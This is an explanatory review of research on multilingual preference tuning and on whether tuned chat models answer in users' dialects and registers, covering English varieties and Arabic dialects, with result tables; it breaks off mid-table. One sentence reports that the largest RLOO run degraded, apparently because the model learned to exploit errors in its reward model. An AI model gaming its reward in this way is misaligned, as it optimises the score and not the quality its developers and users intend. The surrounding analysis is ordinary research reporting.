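Okapi, a 2023 project, was an early attempt to preference-tune models in many languages. It covered 26 languages other than English, one at a time. Its team translated English instructions, had multilingual models answer them, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Later multilingual models without any preference tuning outperformed the Okapi models, but they were built on different base models, so the comparison doesn't show whether preference tuning helped or hurt.

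In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) suspected that translated data caused Okapi's weak results. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, they started from Aya 23 8B, an open model from Cohere that had gone through pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but no preference tuning.

They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Each prompt then got two answers. Cohere's Command R+, a model trained for many languages, answered directly in the language of the prompt. Command, an older model that is mainly good at English, answered in English, and a translation system turned its answer into the other language. Cohere's reward model then ranked the two answers, placing the translated one lower 91% of the time.

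In this design, English and Turkish pairs both contrast a stronger model with a weaker one, but the Turkish pairs also contrast original writing with translation. As a side effect, the Turkish data teach the model to avoid text that sounds translated, which the English data can't do. This may explain some of the benefit of adding languages.

There were four data mixtures:

- 50,000 English prompts;
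- 50,000 prompts split evenly between English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese;
- 50,000 prompts split evenly between all 23 languages, or about 2,200 each;
- 230,000 prompts, with 10,000 in each of the 23 languages.

On each mixture, Dang and colleagues trained one model with DPO and one with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the form of RLHF that Barnhart and colleagues also used. DPO is an offline method, since it learns from a fixed file of pairs. RLOO is online. The model writes $k$ new answers to each prompt as training goes on, the reward model scores them, and each step moves the model's parameters in the direction

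$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(s_i-\bar{s}_{-i}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The term $\bar{s}_{-i}$ is the average for the other answers, which gives the method its name, and $\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely.

Dang and colleagues used two answers per prompt. With $k=2$ the formula simplifies to

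$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_1-s_2)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

Like a DPO step, this makes one answer more likely and the other less likely. But the model generates both answers itself, and the size of the step depends on the difference between their scores. If the reward model scores good and bad Bengali answers nearly alike, the steps are small and the model learns little in Bengali. DPO doesn't depend on this difference, because its stored pairs record only which answer won.

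GPT-4 Turbo judged each tuned model's answers against the original Aya's on 200 prompts per language, translated from English. It was instructed to look for answers in the right language, so an English reply to a Turkish prompt should lose.

### English against the other 22 languages

The table shows net win rates against the original model, in percentage points. The published paper gives some of the averages for the other languages, and the rest are calculated from its averages over all 23 languages or its per-language results.

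| Method and training data | English | Other 22 languages | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | +18.5 | +2.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO, 5 languages | +22.0 | +3.9 | 18.1 |
| DPO, 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | +8.0 | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| DPO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | +26.5 | +10.6 | 15.9 |
| RLOO, English only | +9.0 | +7.3 | 1.7 |
| RLOO, 5 languages | +25.0 | +18.3 | 6.7 |
| RLOO, 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 |
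| RLOO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | +18.0 | +16.3 | 1.7 |

English-only DPO seems to have helped English and done almost nothing for anyone else, while English-only RLOO helped everyone about equally. With only 200 English prompts, how much of this is noise? Each comparison counts as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If $w$ is the share of wins, $l$ the share of losses and $n$ the number of prompts, the standard error of the net win rate is

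$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}$$

English-only DPO won 52% of its English comparisons and lost 33.5%. The difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, so its 95% margin is about 13 points either way. The average over 22 languages covers 4,400 comparisons, so its margin could be as small as 3 points. It is probably somewhat larger, because every language uses translations of the same 200 prompts, and an unrepresentative set would affect them all.

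By this standard, English-only DPO did improve English, but the +2.0 in the other languages is indistinguishable from zero. English's lead of 16.5 points is distinguishable from zero, though only just. The lead is more believable because English led by about as much in the two other DPO runs with at least 10,000 English pairs. The exception is the run with only about 2,200 English pairs, where English gained 8 points. So DPO seems to favour English when it has plenty of English training data.

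For RLOO, any lead for English is well within the margin of error. English-only RLOO's 9-point gain in English could be zero, while the +7.3 in other languages is probably real, the opposite of the pattern for English-only DPO. Training in five languages raised the average in the 18 languages outside the training data to +19.4, a rise larger than the sampling error.

The four non-English languages in the five-language mixture got no visible advantage from having their own data. The published averages imply that they gained about 13 points with RLOO, while the languages without data gained about 19. With DPO, both groups gained about 4. A mixture of languages seems to help because what the model learns from any of them carries over to other languages.

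The evidence that RLOO treats languages more equally than DPO is weaker. The English-only runs differ in their English lead by 14.8 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points. Dang and colleagues also compared the DPO and RLOO models directly, and the results don't always agree with the table. On the largest mixture, DPO beat the original Aya in English by more than RLOO did (26.5 points against 18.0), yet RLOO beat DPO by 15 points when the judge compared the two in English. Noise in the English figures would explain an inconsistency of this size, although a judge's preferences can also be inconsistent in themselves.

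Some of the apparent lead could come from the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. If it chose at random in a fifth of its comparisons in some language, the net win rate there would shrink by a fifth. So if it judges Greek or Hebrew less accurately, the gains in those languages could look too small. Such errors can't explain much of the DPO result, though, because RLOO produced gains of 19.4 points in the 18 untrained languages under the same judge.

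Answer length may also bias the results, since language models used as judges often rate longer answers higher. On a separate summarization test in 15 languages, the original Aya wrote 138 tokens on average, the best RLOO model 171 and the best DPO model 234. RLOO still won by far more, with a net win rate of +45.4 in its best run compared with +19.2 for DPO. Length therefore can't explain RLOO's advantage over DPO on that test, though it might explain some of DPO's gains.

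These margins cover only the choice of prompts and the randomness in the answers. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and Dang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each. The largest RLOO run got markedly worse after half a pass through the data. They suggest this happened because the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

### Gains everywhere do not close a gap

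After RLOO on the largest mixture, the net win rate was positive in all 23 languages, from +7.0 in French to +36.0 in Hindi. Thirteen of these results each exceed the margin of error. English ranked in the middle, at 12th. The spread between languages is only slightly wider than sampling error alone would produce, so there is little sign that this run helped some languages more than others.

DPO on the same data gave a less even result. English gained the most, 26.5 points, closely followed by Hindi and Romanian. Czech and Russian barely changed, and Spanish fell by 10.5 points. Eight languages clearly improved, and the spread is wider than chance would readily explain. The amount of text available in each language doesn't explain the order, since Spanish has far more than Romanian.

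Even the RLOO result shows gains without showing whether the gap between languages narrowed. If Aya's English answers were better to begin with, the gap narrows only if other languages improve more than English. Win rates alone can't establish that, because the same 18-point difference in win rate may reflect different improvements in quality in different languages.

Tests with right and wrong answers do allow a comparison of levels. On a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Dang and colleagues report these scores:

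| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 54.6% | 48.2% | 6.4 |
| after DPO | 54.9% | 48.5% | 6.4 |
| after RLOO | 54.0% | 48.0% | 6.0 |

Preference tuning barely changed the gap between English and Hindi, the weakest of the 15 languages. The gap was 14.9 points both before and after DPO, and 14.2 after RLOO. This is unsurprising if preference tuning mostly changes style, as Lambert argues, because multiple-choice tests barely measure style. A model's Hindi writing can therefore improve noticeably without any gain in the knowledge it shows in Hindi.

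### Languages the model barely knows

Aya's pretraining and SFT data covered all 23 of its languages, so the languages that Dang and colleagues call "unseen" were missing only from the preference data. The 23 languages do not include Swahili or Bengali.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Language Chain in Alignment*. They started from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are much weaker outside English. For each of five languages, they had GPT-5 translate 3,000 English preference examples, then trained the models on 90% of the translated pairs together with the English originals. The training combined DPO with ordinary imitation of the preferred answers. They then had GPT-5 compare the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with those of SFT versions of the same models.

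Each cell below gives the preference-tuned model's win rate against the SFT model, first in the non-English language and then in English, from the same training run. A win rate of 50% means the two models are tied, and the margin of error is about 3.5 points.

| Trained with English and | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 58.5% / 55.7% | 60.4% / 58.5% | 56.1% / 65.6% |
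| Indonesian | 58.9% / 56.5% | 60.4% / 61.3% | 58.5% / 61.1% |
| Korean | 55.4% / 58.3% | 66.0% / 56.8% | 52.9% / 69.7% |
| Swahili | 38.1% / 56.5% | 47.0% / 58.0% | 27.3% / 54.9% |
| Bengali | 35.7% / 52.4% | 36.9% / 57.8% | 24.6% / 55.5% |

In the two Llama models, Chinese, Indonesian and Korean improved about as much as English, and sometimes more. In Swahili and Bengali, the judge preferred the SFT model's answers in all six runs, although the Llama 3 result for Swahili is within the margin of error. English improved in the same six runs, though its smallest gain is also within the margin of error.

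Here the win rates are enough to show that the gap widened on any measure, because English improved while Bengali got worse, and English answers were almost certainly better to begin with in these models. The decline in Bengali wasn't caused by leaving it out of the training data, which included a Bengali translation of each English pair.

A second measure only partly supports this. Lee and colleagues also scored the Swahili answers with a separate reward model. The average score fell sharply for Mistral, from −0.67 to −1.52, but barely changed for Llama 2 and rose slightly for Llama 3. Either the reward model or GPT-5 may be a poor judge of Swahili. The Bengali results, where every win rate is below 37%, have no second check.

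Lee and colleagues think preference training becomes unstable when a model is too weak in the language. This is plausible but untested, because they did not vary the amount of Swahili or Bengali in the starting models. They found that a method that also ranks the English versions of each answer raised Llama 3's win rate in Swahili to 62.2%, using the same examples. So preference tuning in Swahili does not have to cause losses, even with these translations.

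### Does online training spread its gains more evenly?

Dang and colleagues' results suggest that training on answers the model generates during training carries over to other languages better than training on preference pairs collected beforehand. Later work gives this some support, but most of it used rewards for correct answers rather than preferred ones.

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, compared DPO with GRPO, an online method. GRPO resembles RLOO, but works with groups of answers and rescales the scores within each group. The researchers trained three small chat models on 4,885 preference examples in 14 languages, annotated by native speakers. GRPO rewarded answers based on how closely they matched a good reference answer in meaning. The table shows the change, in points, in the average score over five tests for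 languages inside and outside the training data.

| Starting model | DPO, inside | DPO, outside | GRPO, inside | GRPO, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.7 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

GRPO did slightly better than DPO in every column, which agrees with Dang and colleagues, but it wasn't reliably more even across languages. Most of Qwen's improvement was in languages in the training data. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 43.4% in those languages and from 10.5% to 12.9% in the others. The other changes in the table are small and could easily be due to chance.

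In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave a base model, Qwen2.5 3B, either SFT or online reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, so it involved no preferences at all. It is still informative about how online training in one language affects others. These are the scores on a multilingual mathematics test after training on English problems only:

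| Model | English | German | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.4% | 33.5% | 17.6% | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| SFT | 64.7% | 50.7% | 44.1% | 26.2% | 6.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 70.8% | 61.0% | 47.5% | 9.5% |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between English and German from 30 points to 15. It also raised the Bengali score from 1.2% to 47.5% without any Bengali examples. The model can't have learned Bengali from English arithmetic, so the base model must already have had most of the ability, hidden by badly formed answers or something similar. Swahili gained only two points, and its gap to English grew from 56 points to 76.

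Which languages fall behind depends on the base model. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM3 3B, another small open model, English rose from 29.3% to 87.3% and Bengali only from 5.7% to 22.2%, nearly tripling the gap between them. In both models, reinforcement learning beat SFT in all ten languages tested, but it also widened some of the gaps between languages.

### When accuracy hides a loss

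A right answer is less useful to someone who can't follow the reasoning behind it. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models 70 competition mathematics problems in eleven languages and prompted them to reason in the language of the problem. They checked both the final answer and the language of the visible reasoning.

The released Qwen3 4B solved 92.9% of the English problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and 91.4% of the Spanish and Arabic ones. But it reasoned almost entirely in English on the Spanish and Arabic problems, while on Chinese and Russian problems it nearly always reasoned in the language of the problem. It solved only 54.3% of the Swahili problems and never produced a correct solution with its reasoning in Swahili.

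Li and colleagues then put the model through further training. The figures in this table are averages over Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

| Qwen3 4B | Correct answers per attempt | Reasoning in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% |
| After multilingual SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% |

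SFT on worked solutions in six languages almost eliminated the switch to English but lowered accuracy. The last two rows show separate runs that both started from that SFT model. They ended with nearly the same accuracy, but rewarding correctness alone brought English reasoning back. That reward favoured neither English nor Arabic, so the model probably switched because its earlier training had already made it tend to reason in English.

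These rewards came from a program that checks answers, not from human or model preferences, and a model can reason in English and still write its final reply in Arabic. But the experiment shows that a reward that ignores language can change the language a model uses without the problem showing up in accuracy scores. Preference tuning could have the same effect if judges or reward models don't account for the language of an answer.

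### What newer models can tell us

Few published studies report a model's results in several languages after each stage of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Those that come close usually have another purpose. *Tower+* (2025), for example, evaluates a translation-focused model after each stage to measure how well it balances translation with general ability.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) provides one of the few direct comparisons, reporting scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after DPO. The largest change was on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions in English, from 40.7 to 56.2. Scores on six Russian tests of knowledge and understanding rose or fell by one point or less.

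These results don't show whether DPO helped English more than Russian. None of the Russian tests measures instruction following, the skill that improved so much in English, so Russian instruction following may have improved a lot or not at all. On MMLU, the only test reported in both languages, English went from 46.2 to 46.4 and Russian stayed at 41.2.

Developers of the largest models now publish more about how their models perform across languages, though only for the finished versions. Anthropic first included the accuracy gap between English and lower-resource languages in a system card in February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *Multilingual support* page compares its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score.

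An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covered five older models on a 14-language translation of MMLU. The best model for each language reached 96.8% of the English score in Hindi, 95.7% in Bengali, 91.1% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. The weakest model reached 78.3% in Swahili and 52.7% in Yoruba. The choice among these models therefore mattered much more for Yoruba speakers than for Hindi speakers, for whom it made little difference.

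Reporting scores as percentages of the English score also makes gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in English (an invented figure). At 80.3% of that score, it gets about 72% right in Yoruba and makes nearly three times as many errors. Since Anthropic doesn't publish the same scores for earlier checkpoints, outsiders can't tell whether preference tuning made that ratio better or worse.

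## Do preference-tuned models still answer in the user's dialect and register?

By default, preference-tuned models mostly don't answer in the user's dialect or register. Chat models tend to reply in Standard English whichever variety of English the user writes in, and they often answer Arabic dialects in Standard Arabic. In the open models that researchers have followed through training, both SFT and preference tuning push replies toward the standard variety. Whether that makes the answers worse depends on what users want, and speakers of the same dialect want different things.

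### What dialect speakers ask for

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how a language model should write in seven situations, from workplace assistants to text messages. The options included Standard English, AAE, automatic adaptation to the user and a switch the user controls. In most situations, people favoured Standard English or the switch. They preferred Standard English for email, but support for automatic adaptation was higher for text messages.

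Speakers of German dialects are also divided over whether chatbots should use their dialect. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 of them and found that 52% thought a chatbot that understands their dialect would be useful, but only 34% wanted one that answers in it. Some worried that a machine's version of their dialect would be inaccurate. The share among dialect speakers in general may be lower than 34%, because about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect, and these respondents were keener on chatbots that write it.

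Many people want a model to understand their dialect but not to write in it. Because users differ so much in what they want, how a model responds when asked to use a dialect matters as much as what it does by default.

### ChatGPT's replies to ten varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply to about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English. They picked ten distinctive features of each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. The replies kept 78% of the features of Standard American English and 72% of those of Standard British English. The figure was between 10% and 16% for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and 4% or less for AAE and Irish, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English.

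The contrast between 78% and 3% exaggerates the difference in treatment, because the features counted for British English include the -s in "that helps", which almost any reply in Standard English contains, whatever the user wrote. Spelling is a clearer sign of whether replies follow the user's dialect. The share of texts with British spelling was 40 percentage points lower in the replies to British users than in the users' own messages, so replies shifted toward American English even when the user wrote in a prestigious variety.

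Native speakers then rated replies to the other eight varieties 19% worse than replies to the two standard ones on stereotyping, 25% worse on demeaning content, 15% worse on condescension and 9% worse on comprehension. These ratings matter more than the feature counts, since few people would want condescending replies in any variety. But the messages came from different sources, including letters, Reddit posts, tweets and text messages. Their topics and registers differed along with their dialects, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

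The results also can't show which stage of training is responsible, because OpenAI has not released the earlier checkpoints of GPT-3.5.

### Following the habit through each training stage

Kou and colleagues deal with both problems. A program rewrote their 287 requests, for things like advice, instructions and creative writing, in British, Australian and Appalachian English, AAE, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, and in informal and formal Standard English, without changing the content. They study ten model lines for which every post-training stage is public. Each checkpoint answered every version six times.

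Their main measure, the convergence ratio, compares replies to a variety $v$ with replies to the same requests in Standard American English:

$$\mathrm{CR}_v = \frac{D_v(\text{replies to } v) - D_v(\text{replies to Standard})}{D_v(\text{requests in } v) - D_v(\text{requests in Standard})}$$

$D_v$ is the density of the variety's features in a text. For AAE, it is the share of possible places for a feature where it actually appears. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, it is the number of features per 100 words. Suppose British requests contain five British spellings per 100 words and their American versions contain none. If replies to the British requests contain 1.2 and replies to the American ones contain 0.2, the ratio is (1.2 − 0.2) / (5 − 0), or 0.2. The ratio is 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if they don't differ at all. Four-word sequences copied from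 the request don't count, so a model can't raise the ratio by repeating the user's phrases.

For OLMo 2 7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. It was 0.060 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The table shows this ratio for the seven model lines with a public base model.

| Model line | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
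| OLMo 2 1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 |

On average, about two thirds of the fall came during SFT, which fits what Ryan and colleagues found for accuracy. That share is uncertain because base models need a different kind of prompt from chat models. Kou and colleagues tried three ways of prompting the base models in six model lines, and British spelling fell during SFT under all three in only three of those lines. The effect of DPO is easier to trust because the prompt format stays the same. DPO lowered the ratio for British spelling in nine of the ten lines, all except OLMo 3.1 32B.

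### Casual users, formal users and speakers of AAE

Replies also adapted less to casual users after DPO. In OLMo 2 7B, the ratio for informal Standard English fell from 0.039 after SFT to 0.009 after DPO, and it fell at the DPO stage in all ten lines. The base model's ratio ranges from 0.023 to 0.413 depending on how it is prompted, so the effect of SFT on informality is unclear.

After DPO, the replies still became more formal when the request was formal, with a ratio of 0.141. A tuned model therefore adjusts to users who write formally but hardly at all to those who write casually.

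Kou and colleagues compared replies to speakers of stigmatised varieties with replies to equally casual users of Standard English. After DPO, the replies to dialect speakers were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons and more formal in none. This contradicted their prediction that models would be more formal with dialect speakers.

The base OLMo 2 7B model matched users' AAE very little. Its ratio was 0.022 when it continued the user's text and 0.001 when the request appeared in a chat transcript. After SFT the ratio was near zero, so DPO could hardly lower it further.

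That result is based on only five features of African American English, such as "ain't" and "y'all", which Kou and colleagues counted in ordinary replies. They left out two of the best-known features, the missing -s in "my sister, who keep dragging me" and the missing "is" or "are", because their software flagged too many false examples of them. A model that picked up only those two features would appear not to match the user.

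Real AAE also produced more matching than the constructed requests did. On 225 tweets, the base OLMo 2 7B had a ratio of 0.150 with a chat model's prompt format, close to its result for British spelling. The ratio was 0.008 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO. With the transcript format, however, the base model's ratio on the same tweets was only 0.003. If SFT removed a real tendency to match AAE, the loss came before preference tuning.

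Before running the main experiments, Kou and colleagues predicted that preference tuning would widen the split between prestigious and stigmatised ways of writing, measured as the average ratio for British, informal and formal English minus the average for the stigmatised varieties. Instead, the split was smaller after DPO than at the first released stage in all ten model lines. In OLMo 2 7B, it fell from 0.230 to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. The split shrank because replies to British and casual users lost most of the matching they had, and speakers of stigmatised varieties gained nothing from the change.

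Commercial chatbots show a less uniform pattern. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of the requests to five of them, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ratio was between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling and no higher than 0.009 for AAE, but for Nigerian Pidgin it ranged from 0.116 to 0.502, far above any of the tuned open models. This may be because developers train chatbots to answer in the language of the prompt, and some of their data counts Pidgin as a language. AAE might simply count as English, so the chatbots would not adapt their replies to it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result shows that post-training does not necessarily remove every stigmatised variety from a model's answers.

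### The matching bonus

Two models can give identical Standard English replies even if training has changed their underlying probabilities in different ways. To detect such changes, Kou and colleagues calculate what they call a matching bonus. For AAE, it works like this:

1. Take the SFT model's reply to a request in Standard English, and use a program to rewrite the reply in AAE. The two versions have the same content.
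2. For each version, measure how much more or less likely DPO made it. This is $h_\theta$ from the DPO loss, divided by the number of tokens.
3. With the AAE request as the prompt, subtract the change for the standard version from the change for the AAE version.
4. Do the same with the Standard English request as the prompt, and subtract the result from that of step 3.

In symbols, with $\hat h$ for the change per token, the bonus is

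$$\mathrm{MB}_v = \big[\hat h(x_v,y_v)-\hat h(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big]-\big[\hat h(x_{\text{std}},y_v)-\hat h(x_{\text{std}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

Here $x_v$ and $x_{\text{std}}$ are the two versions of the request, and $y_v$ and $y_{\text{std}}$ the two versions of the reply.

Suppose that when the request is in AAE, DPO raises the log probability of the AAE reply by 0.02 per token and that of the standard reply by 0.05, a difference of −0.03. When the request is in Standard English, the increases are 0.03 and 0.05, a difference of −0.02. The bonus is −0.03 − (−0.02), or −0.01. DPO has shifted the model toward the standard reply in both cases, and slightly more when the user writes AAE. If the shift were the same for both users, the bonus would be zero, so the bonus measures whether training favors adapting to the user's dialect but misses any penalty on AAE that applies equally to everyone.

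The table gives the bonuses for the DPO stage, multiplied by 100. The raw contrast is the average bonus for British and Australian spelling minus the average for AAE and Singlish.

| Model line | British | AAE | Singlish | Adjusted contrast | Raw contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
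| OLMo 2 32B | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | −3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.9 | −1.8 | −2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The adjusted contrast is positive in all ten lines, and its confidence interval excludes zero in each. In most lines, the contrast comes mainly from a negative bonus for AAE rather than from DPO encouraging British spelling, as the British bonus is often close to zero. The adjusted contrast averages 0.020 per token across the lines. Over a 100-token reply, that adds up to 2 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about seven in relative probability. This barely changes the replies themselves, because the AAE version was already so unlikely before DPO.

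### How far to trust the adjusted result

Kou and colleagues use a regression to estimate the contrast between varieties for replies with the same starting probability and length. They adjust for starting probability because some updates make unlikely replies more probable in general. Dialect replies start out less likely than standard ones, so they benefit from such an update whatever its effect on dialect. This effect was strongest in OLMo 2 32B, where the bonus was positive for every variety and largest for Singlish.

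This is a reasonable way to test whether variety matters beyond how rare the wording is. But AAE replies are in fact rarer, and the raw contrast measures what training did to them. That contrast is positive in nine of the ten lines and negative in OLMo 2 32B. It averages 0.011 per token across all ten, with a confidence interval whose lower bound is zero.

Another weakness is that Kou and colleagues added the adjusted test after registering their plan, and fitted it to each line after seeing the results for the 32B model. Their originally planned test also pointed towards the prestigious varieties in nine lines, but clearly in only two. Its pooled estimate was 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041. The agreement across ten lines is still impressive, although seven come from closely related OLMo and Tülu 3 recipes and may share data.

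Prestige may not explain the contrast either. The British and Australian versions differ from American English only in spelling, such as "colour", whereas the AAE and Singlish versions also change grammar and vocabulary. As a partial check, Kou and colleagues compared British spelling with Singlish particles such as "lah", since both involve single words. The two had opposite signs in seven of the ten lines, but adding a particle still departs further from Standard English than changing a spelling does.

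The preference data contain little about dialect. Software flagged features of AAE or Singlish in only 0.81% of the prompts used for OLMo 2 7B, and many of those hits were probably false. After prompts with AAE features, the preferred and rejected replies contained the same amount of AAE 87% of the time. So these models' avoidance of AAE is more likely a side effect of training towards the polished style that judges reward. They probably did not learn it from pairs in which an AAE reply lost. Reward models that give dialect lower scores would also discourage its use.

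### Arabic dialects and Modern Standard Arabic

Replying in the standard variety can be a bigger problem for Arabic speakers. They grow up speaking a local dialect and only later learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the language of formal writing and education, so those with little schooling may not read it well. The dialects also differ greatly from one another. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. When someone writes a casual message in dialect, a reply in MSA is in a different variety and a more formal register.

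*AL-QASIDA* tested nine models on dialects from eight countries: Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. The prompts used everyday phrases, encyclopedia text, tweets and song lyrics. Robinson and colleagues scored each reply by multiplying two estimates, how dialectal the text is (0 for pure Modern Standard Arabic, 1 for pure dialect) and how likely it is to come from the right country. The score is strict because many sentences are equally natural in neighbouring countries, which lowers the second estimate.

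The models that best kept the user's dialect were the base version of Cohere's Command R+ and both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, followed by the base version of Command R. The post-trained Command models and GPT-4o did worse. Most failures were replies in Modern Standard Arabic rather than another dialect. These results are evidence that post-training can push a model towards the standard language, as happened with British spelling.

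By contrast, Llama 3.1's post-trained version kept the dialect about as well as its base version, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't always cause this loss. Like any comparison with a base model, though, this one can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic judged that the base Command R+ stayed closer to the right dialect than the tuned version, partly because it repeated the prompt. But its answers were much less fluent and often failed to do what the user had asked. Most people would prefer a helpful answer in Modern Standard Arabic to an unhelpful one in Egyptian.

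### Arabic models in 2026

Some newer results suggest that the lean towards Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) begins in pretraining. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that five pretrained models give to equivalent sentences in MSA and in the Arabic of three Egyptian cities. Four models most often gave the highest probability to the MSA sentence. The exception was NileChat, whose developers had continued its pretraining on Egyptian text.

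Models can also favour one Egyptian dialect over another. Eida and colleagues took sentences in Sa'idi, the less prestigious dialect of southern Egypt, and changed a feature to its Cairo equivalent. Four of the models, including NileChat, gave the Cairo version the highest probability about 80% of the time. Data labelled "Egyptian" may therefore help speakers in Cairo much more than those in the south.

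The strongest models understand dialect about as well as MSA, so poor understanding doesn't explain why they answer in MSA. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, each in MSA and in the local dialect. The models had to pick the culturally appropriate reply from three options. GPT-5 chose correctly 94.3% of the time in MSA and 94.8% in dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.2% and 93.9%. Nine of the ten smaller models did worse in dialect, by 1.3 to 6.7 points. The tenth, Qwen 3 8B, scored 35.4% in both, barely above chance, so its equal scores are weak evidence that it understands both equally well.

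*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) tested another possibility, that models process dialect by converting it internally into MSA, and found no sign of it. The study compared the models' internal activations for parallel travel phrases in MSA and 25 city dialects, checking whether the activations for each dialect resembled those for another variety more than their own. If models were converting dialect into MSA, MSA would account for far more than its share of these matches, but each of the 26 varieties accounted for close to an equal share, about 4%.

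This fits the idea that models default to MSA in their output, but the evidence is inconclusive because the phrases cover a single topic and the dialects overlapped heavily inside the models. Sallouh and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Elshabrawy and colleagues that separating the dialects from MSA during fine-tuning improved dialect writing, which suggests that the overlap itself can make dialect writing worse.

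Training data can affect how dialectal a model's output is. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) reports that Jais 2 70B, whose developers used a lot of dialect text, produced more dialectal translations than general-purpose models. EuroLLM 9B more often produced standard or mixed Arabic, though the two models also differ greatly in size. In a more direct test, Alali and Issam (*Maastricht University at AMIYA*, 2026) adapted an existing model to Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic. They trained small sets of added weights on dialect text and translations, merged them, and took dialect into account when selecting among candidate outputs. The merging and selection made the output more dialectal without losing its meaning.

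### Lost ability or a default?

Tuned models can usually reply in a dialect of English when asked, which suggests that post-training has not erased what they knew of it. Kou and colleagues told three tuned models which variety the user was writing in and to reply in the same one. The table shows how often features of the variety then appeared, as a percentage of their rate in authentic text.

| Model after DPO | AAE, on request | AAE, by default | Singlish, on request | Singlish, by default |
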